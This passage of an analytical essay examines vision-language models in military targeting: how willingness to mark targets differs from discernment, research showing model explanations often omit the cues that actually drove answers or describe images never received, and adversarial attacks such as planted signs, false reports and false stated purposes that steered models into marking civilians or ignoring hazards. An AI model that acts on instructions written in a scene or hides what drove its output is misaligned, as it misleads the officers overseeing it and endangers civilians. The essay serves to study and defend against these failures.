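A model can spare a school because it recognises the school or because it won't mark anything, and the Vals figures don't separate these two reasons. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of satellite responses, so it can't have marked the school in more than 6 percent. Opus 5.5 marked something in 92 percent. The older model's low rate makes it look safer but is almost no evidence of whether it could tell the school from the base. Grok's rate fell from 44 percent to 13 percent over about the same period, which likewise doesn't show that it became better at recognising civilian buildings.

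Vals links the change at Anthropic to the constitution the company published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave. The researchers say it lacks an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. This explanation may be right, but other things also changed between the two models, and Anthropic did not directly answer Bloomberg's question about it. If so, it explains only the change in the models' willingness.

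To measure discernment, a tester needs two rates for the same model:

P(mark | lawful target) and P(mark | protected)

The first is the probability that the model marks a given lawful target, and the second is the probability that it marks a given legally protected object. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio, the same kind of number as the "3 to 1 for military" in the truck example. A ratio of 1 means that a mark carries no information, because the model marks both kinds of object equally often.

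Take two invented models and a village with 10 lawful targets and 90 protected buildings:

| | Reluctant model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of marking lawful targets | 4% | 90% |
| Rate of marking protected buildings | 4% | 9% |
| Ratio | 1 | 10 |
| Lawful targets marked, on average | 0.4 | 9 |
| Protected buildings marked, on average | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Share of marks on lawful targets | 10% | 53% |

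A test that showed only protected buildings would rank the reluctant model first, because it marks 4 percent of them while the eager model marks 9 percent. Yet the reluctant model's marks are no better than choosing buildings at random. The eager model discriminates well, but nearly half of its marks are wrong because protected buildings are so common in the village. The ratio measures how much a mark should change an officer's mind, but it can't replace the second rate, which measures how many protected places the model puts at risk.

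The model's willingness to cooperate does not affect the ratio, provided that willingness stays the same whether or not protected people are in the picture. Suppose the model cooperates with probability w and, when it does, marks a given lawful target with probability a and a given protected object with probability b. The two rates are then w × a and w × b, and their ratio is a/b.

Reluctance to mark anything could explain why GPT-6 Astra never marked the school in 32 plain satellite runs. In the game version, Astra marked something in 92 percent of drone responses and the school in 28 percent of satellite runs. With plain drone requests, it marked something in 6 percent of responses. If it was equally reluctant with plain satellite requests, and as able to recognise a school as in the game version, it would mark the school in about 0.06 × 0.28 / 0.92 of those runs, which is 1.8 percent.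 At that rate, the chance of no marks on the school in 32 runs is about 55 percent. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the same calculation gives a chance of only about 8 percent, so reluctance is a weaker explanation there.

The assumptions could easily be wrong. A model may recognise the school and still mark it because nobody gets hurt in a game. If so, the game figures would underestimate what OpenAI's models can recognise.

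Reluctance can't be the explanation for Opus 5.5, and the published figures limit how well it could have distinguished the base from the school at this one site. It marked the school in 69 percent of runs and can't have marked the base in more than 100 percent, so the ratio of its base rate to its school rate is at most about 1.45. If an officer thought a building was equally likely to be military or civilian, a mark from Opus 5.5 should raise the military probability from 50 percent to 59 percent at most. The corresponding maximum ratios are about 2.5 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 3.2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The actual ratios depend on how often each model marked the base, which could be counted from the same runs because the images include both sites.

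The condition on w may also fail in a way that counts in a model's favour. A model that refuses more often when civilians are in view discriminates through its refusals. GPT-6 Astra seems to have done this in the survey, where it cooperated until the images showed casualties and then stopped. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have done it too, since it sent the drone only to empty locations when it controlled the route. A tester could check for this by showing a model pairs of scenes that are identical except that one contains protected people, and comparing how often it refuses each.

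A version built for a military customer might lack this discernment, since the customer would presumably want fewer refusals. If developers train the refusals away, w approaches 1 for every scene, and the school's protection then depends on b and on whoever reviews the marks.

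## Whether the models' explanations can be trusted

An officer who reviews a VLM's labels may also get reasons for them. Suppose a VLM labels a building in a satellite image "barracks" and adds that it has a guarded gate, trucks in the yard and people in matching clothes lined up outside. Unlike a detector's box and confidence score, this description seems to give the officer reasons he can assess, since he can look for the gate, count the trucks and ask whether a barracks is the best explanation for them. Whether this is a real check on the label depends on what kind of explanation the description is.

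### Plausible, accurate and faithful

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, accurate if the things it describes are in the scene, and faithful if it reflects what produced the model's output. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) with formalising the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

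A model might label a building "barracks" and cite a gate, trucks and people, all of which are in the image. If it chose the label because an old file note in the prompt called the building that, and would have done so even if the yard were empty, the explanation is plausible and accurate but unfaithful. If the model instead mistakes a water tank for a fuel tank, bases its label on that and cites the fuel tank as its reason, the explanation is faithful but inaccurate.

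The officer can check the facts in the model's explanation against the picture, if the picture is good enough. If those facts are conclusive, they support "barracks" however the model reached its answer. But a school can also have a guarded gate, delivery trucks and lines of people in matching clothes. The officer needs to know that the label came from an old note so that he can check the note.

### Cues that models follow without mentioning

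Reading an explanation doesn't reveal whether it is faithful. To test this, researchers add a cue to the input that shouldn't affect the answer, check whether it does, and then see whether the explanation mentions it. In an early test of text-only models, Turpin and colleagues (2023) used cues such as the order of the answer options and found that a cue could change the answer without appearing in the stated reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option D, and found the same problem in models trained to reason at length before answering.

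In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) extended the method to images. They asked models 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a coloured box, was closer to the camera. The cues were either in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around one option, or in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. When a cue changed the answer, they counted the explanation as faithful only if it gave the cue as a reason.

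Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, mentioned the cues far more often than the other models, which almost never did. But even those models mentioned visual cues less often than written ones. This matters for targeting because military software such as Maven often draws boxes on images before anyone interprets them. A VLM given such an image might rely on the box but describe the object as if it had examined it independently. The officer would then think that two systems agreed, when the VLM had partly copied the other system.

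Some of the explanations contradicted the model's conclusion. In one case, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and farther away than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. A reviewer who reads the whole explanation can catch such a contradiction, but companies often don't show users the full reasoning. For OpenAI's o4-mini, Balasubramanian and colleagues had to work from a summary.

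Training a model to mention cues may not stop it from following them. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, about the colours of polygons. They took 50 scenes that it had answered correctly and added marks to the image that suggested a wrong answer. The model chose that answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation didn't mention the marks. When they also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the errors rose to 49, but the errors with no cue mentioned fell from 40 to 6, so a test that measured only whether the model mentioned cues would have recorded a large improvement.

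The explanations were also incomplete when they did mention a cue. For 35 of the 49 wrong answers, the explanation mentioned only the written hint, and for 8 it mentioned the marks on the image. A reviewer could read about the hint, discount it, and never learn that the marks alone would usually have produced the same answer.

Two obvious remedies did little to reduce this model's errors. The first attributed the written suggestion to an "earlier annotator" and added the kind of warning an intelligence note might carry, that it could be wrong. The model still chose the wrong answer in 43 of 49 scenes. The second asked the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes, no cues then went unmentioned, but the number of errors stayed at 39. Across 12 combinations of model and task, this request increased errors in seven, reduced them in three and made no difference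 in two.

Models differ in how often they follow misleading cues. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, followed the marks in only 8 of 48 scenes, and followed the marks and hint together in 24. The largest commercial models may follow such cues less often. But Rahimiakbar and colleagues show that a tester has to measure how often a model follows a misleading cue separately from how often its explanation mentions the cue.

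### Visual evidence that did not drive the answer

Some models appear to show their evidence by zooming in on part of the image and adding the enlarged crop to their reasoning before they answer. An officer who sees a crop of two trucks beside the word "barracks" would naturally assume that the model relied on the trucks.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested this with two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small details in large pictures. They replaced each crop with a different region that barely overlapped it and left the written reasoning unchanged. Accuracy fell by 1.05 percentage points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner, drops small enough to be due to chance. When they put mistakes into the written reasoning and kept the correct crops, accuracy fell by 13.09 points for DeepEyes and 8.20 for Pixel-Reasoner.

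This shows that the crop, which a reviewer would take for the evidence, had little to do with the answer. It doesn't show that the models ignored the picture, since they still had the original image and may have got the answer from that before zooming in. In a separate check, GPT-4o judged that the crops supported 50 percent of DeepEyes' answers and 26 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's.

Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for including crops whether or not they showed anything useful. They trained another model to choose crops that were small but sufficient to answer the question. A wrong crop then lowered its score by 3.66 points, so the crops mattered more than before, but mistakes in the text still lowered it by 17.80. They also found that more faithful reasoning did not consistently bring higher accuracy, so a buyer who chooses a model on accuracy alone may not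 get the more faithful one.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* tests the evidence itself. The researchers used image-editing software to remove one object from each of several thousand photographs, and gave eight open models the original and edited versions. They measured how much the removal shifted the model's probabilities for the possible answers:

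shift = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

Here p_k is the probability of answer k with the object present, and q_k is its probability with the object removed. Suppose removing the trucks lowers "barracks" from 90 to 50 percent and raises "school" from 10 to 50 percent. The shift is half of 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.4. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

The researchers measured the correlation between how much an object shifted a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned that object, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the models reasoned before answering, the correlation averaged 0.20 on one set of photographs and 0.13 on the other. A correlation of 0.20 means that the size of the shift accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in whether the explanation mentions the object. Explanations sometimes left out an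 object that had changed the answer and included one that had made almost no difference.

The explanations did better when the model answered first and explained afterwards, with average correlations of 0.30 and 0.26. This is surprising, because an explanation written after the answer can only justify it. The correlations are still weak, and mentioning an object is a lenient standard, since an explanation can mention the trucks without giving them as a reason for the answer.

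Most models scored far higher, above 0.9, on a second measure in the same study. It counts a failure only if removing the object changes the model's top answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object, and top answers rarely changed. In a sample of 500 images, removing the object changed the answer of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, 9.4 percent of the time when it answered before explaining. Even if its explanations had never mentioned the removed object, it would have scored about 0.91 on that sample. An armed force that buys a model because of a "95 percent faithful" score should ask which of the two measures the seller used.

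### Descriptions of images that were never there

In the most extreme case of unfaithful visual evidence, a model's explanation describes an image the model never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers commonly add to prompts, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. The details included specific car licence plates.

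When the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, it invented findings of disease more often than normal results. The tests covered medicine, science and general images, so they don't show whether a question about military targets would similarly produce invented threats. But a failed image transfer is an ordinary fault, and it could leave an officer with a confident description of a courtyard when the model never received the image.

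The same thing can happen less visibly when the image is present. Asadi and colleagues found that models kept, on average, 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on standard visual tests without the images, mostly by exploiting patterns in the questions. The models' descriptions read like descriptions of real images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that readers can't tell from the output alone that a model ignored the image, so it compares the model's responses with and without the image. If the "barracks" paragraph hardly changes without the satellite photograph, the model didn't base it on the photograph.

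These models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. Asadi and colleagues caution against assuming they will be better, because in their tests the newest version of a model sometimes invented images more often than older versions did.

### What reviewers do with a machine's answer

An unfaithful explanation does less damage if the reviewer is sceptical, but automation bias makes scepticism less likely. It can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong output despite contrary evidence, as when an officer approves "barracks" although the image shows a football pitch. It can also lead a reviewer not to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an officer doesn't check the date of an out-of-date record that the model failed to flag. Officers may also find it more comfortable to defer to the machine, because they then share the blame for a mistake with whoever chose the software.

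The Australian Army has published one of the few experiments with military participants on how vision AI affects decisions to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a person approaching with a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. The trainees clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips had a correct label of the kind vision software produces, some had an incorrect label, and some had no label.

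The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the first 54 trainees had seen the weapons too clearly, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 percent, but the labels still made no significant difference. On the blurred clips, the trainees did best with incorrect labels (72.2 percent) and worst with none (66.7 percent), an order that looks like chance.

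Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical worry about vision AI is premature, at least for simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. That seems a fair reading, but two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to an officer approving targets. The trainees could watch the person themselves, so they had evidence that did not come from the machine. Also, half of the labels in the full set of clips were wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. Users of a system that is right 99.5 percent of the time would have little reason for such distrust and would be less prepared for its errors.

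The labels were also very short, so the experiment can't show how a paragraph of reasons would affect a reviewer's ability to catch errors. Reasons could make the answer easier to check, because an officer who reads "trucks in the yard" knows where to look. They could also keep the officer's attention on the yard and away from the playground behind the building. How convincing reviewers find an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors. *Counterfactual Tests* cites earlier work in which people sometimes preferred explanation methods that conveyed little about the model.

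### A thousand nominations

An invented example illustrates how much depends on what the reviewer sees. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, of which 5 (0.5 percent) are wrong. One reviewer gets independent evidence, such as a recent image and the original records, and catches 80 percent of the wrong nominations. Another sees only the model's account and catches 10 percent. For simplicity, neither reviewer rejects any sound nominations.

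| | Reviewer with independent evidence | Reviewer with only the model's account |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 5 | 5 |
| Caught, on average | 4 | 0.5 |
| Remaining, on average | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nominations approved | 996 | 999.5 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 0.10% | 0.45% |

The second reviewer reduces the error rate only from 0.50 to 0.45 percent. The model would have to make 4.5 times fewer errors, or about one in every 900 nominations, for that reviewer to let through as few wrong targets as the first. If 5 percent of the model's nominations were wrong, 10 errors in every 1,000 nominations would get past the first reviewer and 45 would get past the second.

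An armed force would struggle to notice the difference from the approvals alone. Both reviewers approve more than 99 percent of nominations, and both are nearly always right to do so. The second rejects about one nomination in 2,000, or one every 25 hours of work at the rate of 80 an hour that benvanroo cites for Maven. The simplest way to tell the reviewers apart would be to slip known errors into the list and count how many each one catches.

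The 10 percent is an assumption, but there is a reason to expect a low figure. If the model misread the building, its explanation will probably repeat the error. The reviewer can catch contradictions and gaps in the explanation, but cannot use it to tell a coherent mistake from a correct answer. An officer who relies on the model's description may therefore weigh military advantage against expected harm carefully and still base the decision on the model's misreading of the building.

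Independent evidence also takes time to examine. An officer who has 45 seconds for each target may have the recent image on the screen but never really look at it, and then the 80 percent figure no longer applies.

### Human analysts also rationalise

Defenders of these systems can reply that commanders have always relied on other people's descriptions. Analysts leave things out, write reports that fit their expectations and give tidy reasons for conclusions they reached some other way, as in the shift from "children" to "adolescents" in Uruzgan. A commander can't read the real cause of a judgment from an analyst's brain any more than from a VLM's weights.

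People's explanations can be unfaithful too, so the second reviewer in the example would have much the same trouble with an analyst's report. But an analyst normally knows whether the video arrived, whereas the models in the *Mirage* tests often described images they had never received. Analysts also differ in training and habits, so a second analyst may notice what the first one missed, while a second copy of the same model is likely to repeat the error. If the model misreads a certain kind of school wall, it may do so at every site with such a wall. A commander can also learn over months which analysts exaggerate, but experience with one model may not apply to its replacement.

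An investigator can rerun a model with one input removed, as in the truck example, which gives better evidence of what influenced the answer than the model's own explanation does. This is an advantage over human analysts, who can't forget an old file note before looking at the building again.

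## How opponents can mislead the models

Most of the errors described so far were accidental. A note went out of date, or training had taught a model to expect three stripes on a logo. In war, an opponent has good reason to cause such errors on purpose. An adversarial input is an image, object or text arranged to make a model err.

An opponent can mislead a conventional detector only by changing how objects look to its sensor. To a detector trained on trucks and tanks, writing on a wall is just a pattern of light and dark. A VLM processes the meaning of the writing, along with the intelligence file and the wording of the request. Any of these can change its answer, so its ability to use context gives an opponent more to attack.

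A VLM isn't always easier to fool, because the same information can expose a deception, for instance when a decoy tank has no tracks leading to it or a report places the unit elsewhere.

### The object's appearance

Opponents can hide an object with camouflage or imitate one with a decoy. A less familiar method is to alter an object's texture, which can mislead a network because it may classify objects by surface patterns that people barely notice. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues demonstrated this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) with a 3D-printed turtle that people still saw as a turtle. They altered its surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2.

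The classifier was a conventional one with a fixed list of labels, so this weakness is older than VLMs. The researchers also had full access to it, which an enemy would rarely have. But an enemy may be able to mislead a model without a special texture. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how models can fail in conditions that differ from those they were trained or tested in. For example, a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. An opponent who works out where a model performs badly can choose to operate there.

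### Writing in the scene

The early finding on written labels came from CLIP, which matches images to captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found individual units that responded both to a picture of a thing and to its written name. A word in the picture could therefore partly stand in for the thing. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Multimodal neurons*, describes how writing added to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten labels often worked too, so the method needed "no more technology than pen and paper".

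Later researchers measured how common the problem was. *SCAM* (2025) is a set of photographs of real objects with misleading handwritten words beside them, paired with photographs of the same scenes without the words. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), the accuracy of the 99 models tested on it fell by an average of 26 percent.

Writing in an image can mislead a model as false evidence or as a false instruction, a distinction *QuISE* (2026) draws in its review of earlier attacks. A wrong unit name on a truck is false evidence, while a sign telling a drone where to go is an instruction from someone with no authority to give one. A soldier who sees an enemy sign telling him to turn back knows it isn't an order, but a VLM can't distinguish its user's words from words in the picture as reliably.

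In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how often signs could redirect drones and vehicles controlled by GPT-4o or by InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model. In one experiment, a small robot car approached another vehicle and should have stopped. GPT-4o told it to continue in 4.3 percent of tests without a sign, 87.8 percent with a sign on the vehicle ahead and 92.5 percent with a sign to one side. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4 percent without a sign to 54.3 percent and 42.1 percent, respectively. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that continuing was safe. The model had evidently detected the danger, so a better camera would not have helped.

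In another experiment, closer to targeting, a detector found vehicles in drone images and a VLM checked which one matched a description of a missing police car. Barkley and colleagues tested the same division of labour on tanks, and a good VLM caught nearly all of the detector's mistakes. But with misleading writing on a civilian car, GPT-4o accepted the wrong vehicle in 92 percent of the images that Burbano and colleagues had used to develop the attack, and in 91 percent of images they had held back. So an opponent can attack the same check that corrects the detector's mistakes.

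Burbano and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the model's instructions and could practise on the model. Secrecy should make both harder with a military system. However, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, points to a lack of separation between commercial models and those that militaries deploy. An opponent may therefore be able to practise on a commercial version.

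Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, repeated this kind of test on 12 models, most of them newer. They put printed text in real indoor scenes and took more than 200 photographs through smart glasses. From one metre away, the text produced the attacker's intended answer 67 percent of the time with Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, 41 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, 26 percent with GPT-4o and 12 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. At 2.5 metres, the rates were 29, 30, 0 and 2 percent, respectively. GPT-4o did much worse in the robot car test, which used different signs and a different task. Each rate applies only to the attack and model tested, and an opponent who puts in more work may get a higher one.

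An opponent can also benefit from slowing a model down, even if its answer is still correct. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for longer than necessary. A late answer may be as bad as a wrong one for a drone flying at 20 metres a second.

### False background text and false purposes

An opponent can also mislead a model through the documents that accompany the image, for example by sending false radio messages for the other side to intercept. This exploits the model's tendency to treat a relevant statement as evidence even when the picture contradicts it.

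Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested how false text affects ten older models. They asked the models questions about pictures, each paired with a false description and a warning that the text might be wrong. On everyday photographs, accuracy fell from 79 to 29 percent for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, and from 78 to 71 percent for GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed. Telling the models which source to trust made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text 16.8 percent of the time when told to focus on the text and 14.2 percent when told to focus on the image.

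Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation for such differences. They gave four open models 2,765 questions for which the text and the image supported different answers. They blurred the images and scrambled the text by varying amounts, then fitted this formula to the models' preferences:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π_0

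Here s is the logarithm of the odds the model gives to the text's answer over the image's. e_T is the evidence from the text alone, e_V is the evidence from the image alone (negative when it favours the image's answer), and π_0 is the model's preference before it receives either. The weights β_T and β_V measure how heavily the model counts each source. If both weights are 1, this is the same calculation as in the truck example, written in logarithms.

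On combinations of blur and scrambling not used for fitting, the formula explained 80 to 86 percent of the variation in three models' preferences and 69 percent in the fourth's. With both weights fixed at 1, it explained only 48 to 72 percent. The models seem to blend the two sources, but with a bias that differs by model.

Suppose a satellite image favours "school" over "barracks" by 20 to 1, a planted report favours "barracks" by 8 to 1, and the model starts with even odds. If it weights both sources equally, it chooses "school" by 20 to 8. If smoke weakens the image evidence to 4 to 1, it chooses "barracks" by 8 to 4. A model that gives text a weight of 1.5 would choose "barracks" even with a clear image, because the report would count as 8 to the power of 1.5, or about 23 to 1.

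Hiding an object and planting a false report can reinforce each other. When Barua and colleagues tested pictures of documents, where fine detail matters, slight blurring was enough to make one model switch from the answer shown in the image to the one given in the text. Drone footage is often more degraded than those slightly blurred pictures.

Some false text is already in the files. The Decoder reports that American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. An opponent who knows a record is out of date can benefit from it without planting anything.

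An opponent can lie about the purpose of a request because a model usually can't verify who is asking or why. Vals AI found that models that had refused to mark targets often complied after the stated purpose changed, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*. Changing the stated purpose affects what a model is willing to do more than what it perceives, and it mainly helps someone who already has access to the model.

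### How well the defences work

Adversarial training adds deceptive examples, labeled with the correct answers, to a model's training data. Deng and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on false text even with limited data. It has been studied longest on a simpler problem, small changes to the pixels of tiny photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported the best result to date on that problem, a model that classified 74 percent of altered photographs correctly. Good classifiers get nearly all of the unaltered ones right. This progress took years of work on one well-defined type of attack, and an enemy can choose another.

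Using several sensors should help, since an object has to fool all of them, but it is not a guarantee. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes objects built to go undetected by driving software that combined a camera with a laser scanner. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Extra sensors also don't protect a model against a false report.

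Among defenses against misleading signs, filtering out suspicious text had the largest measured effect. Li and colleagues used software to find text in each image and blur any that it classified as a malicious instruction. On questions about whether a route was safe, the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 100 to 15 percent. The size of this drop is less certain than it looks, because the paper's summary gives a peak of 60 percent for real scenes, while its detailed results give 100 percent. The filter may also miss a false name on a truck, because it looks for text that resembles an instruction.

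Other researchers try to stop the model from reading at all. *Dyslexify* (2025) disables the parts of CLIP that pass on written words. This improved accuracy on misleadingly labelled pictures by up to 22 percent and lowered it on ordinary ones by less than 1 percent. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) makes a similar change to the vision encoders of larger models and also reports gains.

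In targeting, such defences have a drawback that these tests don't measure. The word "press" on a vest, the letters "UN" on a vehicle and a hospital's name on its roof are all meant to stop an attacker from firing. A model that ignores writing is harder to fool but more likely to miss these markings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a defence meant to keep the benefit of reading by checking each sign against the rest of the scene. In its drone-landing example, the defended model rejected a misleading message because people were visible on the roof. The check works only if the image contains something that contradicts the sign, and a view from above may show nothing that contradicts a false unit name.

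Separating data from instructions is a more fundamental approach. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a text-based software agent that fixes its plan from the user's request alone, so text it encounters later can't change the plan. With this protection, the system completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system. On a drone, the same design would block instructions written on a sign, but false information on a sign could still mislead the system because it has to use what it reads as evidence.

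Provenance checks, which record who wrote a text and when, can expose a planted or outdated document, but they would not catch a genuine report from an analyst whom the enemy has deceived. Giving the model the provenance as a caution is probably not enough, because warnings helped little in the tests by Deng and colleagues. It would be safer to withhold doubtful text from the model, or to run the model with and without it.

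All of these figures may overstate how well the defences work, since researchers often test a defence against attacks that were not designed for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences for language models. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

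The American military research agency DARPA has run two programmes on attacks against AI systems. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) began in 2020 and produced public software that lets developers attack their own models and measure the damage. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is building a team to attack military AI systems under realistic conditions. Both are useful mainly for finding weaknesses, so their value depends on whether an armed force then fixes those weaknesses or holds back the system.

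### Whether more capable models are harder to fool

The evidence on whether models have become more robust as they have become more capable supports different conclusions for false documents and for writing in the scene. In every row of the table, a higher figure is worse.

| Attack and measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| False background text, share of accuracy lost | GPT-4o mini: 26% | GPT-4o: 10% |
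| False background text, share of accuracy lost | LLaVA-NeXT-7B: 64% | LLaVA-NeXT-34B: 48% |
| Writing in the scene at one metre, attack success | GPT-4o mini: 12% | GPT-4o: 26% |
| Writing in the scene at one metre, attack success | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 7% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: 26% |
| Writing in the scene at one metre, attack success | Qwen3-VL-30B: 29% | Qwen3-VL-235B: 67% |

The first two rows come from Deng and colleagues and the other three from Li and colleagues. A false document misled GPT-4o less easily than its smaller version, but a sign misled it more easily. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern for writing when it tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on telling real pictures from AI-generated ones. Average accuracy on clean pictures rose with size, but one of the two larger models was the easiest to mislead in seven of ten settings.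 A likely reason is that larger models read small or awkward text better, so they take in more of the attack.

Size is probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues found the Claude models relatively hard to mislead with signs. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, an earlier Claude Sonnet withstood false descriptions of everyday photographs better than any other model, but Claude Haiku lost about half of its accuracy, so a model's developer is no guide to its robustness either. These comparisons show that a buyer shouldn't infer robustness from a high score on ordinary images. None of them includes GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so how the current leading models would do remains unknown from this work.

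### One deception and many copies

Deception works on people too. Ukrainian officials cited by The Washington Post in August 2022 said Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. People also follow a rule much like the one Barua and colleagues fitted to VLMs, giving more weight to whichever sense seems more reliable. This is why a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet. But Barua and colleagues note that people differ in how they weight what they see and hear.

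Those differences offer some protection. If a decoy has a 30 percent chance of fooling any one analyst, and three analysts examine it independently, the chance that it fools all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. Three copies of one model offer little protection, because they tend to make the same errors. The opponent can also try decoys on a copy of the model until one works, and then use it everywhere. In the case of the missing police car, the attack did almost as well on new images as on old ones, which suggests that a successful deception can carry over from one view to another.

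The difference between models and human analysts is easy to overstate. Analysts who share a briefing also share its errors, as they did in Uruzgan, where everyone watching the convoy expected Taliban fighters. A deception is most dangerous before anyone notices it. Once a developer discovers it, they can correct every copy of a model in one update, while an army has to retrain people one by one.

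Using a second model from another developer would restore some of the variety, as long as it doesn't share the weakness. It might share it, because both models may have learned from much the same internet data.

### Ruses, perfidy and who answers

The law of war permits much deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I allows ruses, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy or make him act recklessly without breaking any rule of the law of armed conflict. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law protects him, or requires him to protect others, while intending to betray that belief. Pretending to surrender in order to shoot is perfidy. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the ban on perfidy as customary law,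 which binds all states.

Most deception of a VLM would therefore be lawful. Soldiers may alter the texture of a tank, paint a false unit name on a truck or broadcast false orders for an enemy's software to process. But painting a red cross on an ammunition truck would violate Article 38, which forbids misuse of that emblem whether or not anyone dies. Using the truck's apparent protection to get close enough to kill would also be perfidy.

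Article 37 refers to an adversary's "confidence", but its drafters had no reason to consider false signs that only a machine reads, so it is unclear whose confidence the deceiver has betrayed in such cases. A sensible answer is the confidence of the people who rely on the machine, since they set it to spare whatever carries the sign. Otherwise it would be lawful to fake surrender to a drone, even where doing the same to a soldier would be a crime.

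Article 37 has a more serious gap. It covers perfidy, which makes a lawful target look protected, but an enemy could instead make a school look like a barracks, so that the other side's machine strikes children and the enemy gains from the outrage. This is not perfidy, because it doesn't invite anyone to grant protection. It is also unlikely to be a lawful ruse, because a ruse may not break other rules, and the protocol requires each side to take care to spare civilians. Someone who took control of the weapon and aimed it at the school would plainly be attacking civilians. If they only planted a false report, others would decide whether to strike, and a prosecutor would have to prove both the intention and the causal link.

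Under Article 51(8), an opponent's violations do not release the side that fires from its obligations towards civilians, including precautions. Its commander is usually judged by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A commander who checked a recent image and an independent record, and was still deceived, may have committed no crime. One who approved the model's label in 45 seconds is in a weaker position, particularly if he knew that a planted note could produce that label.

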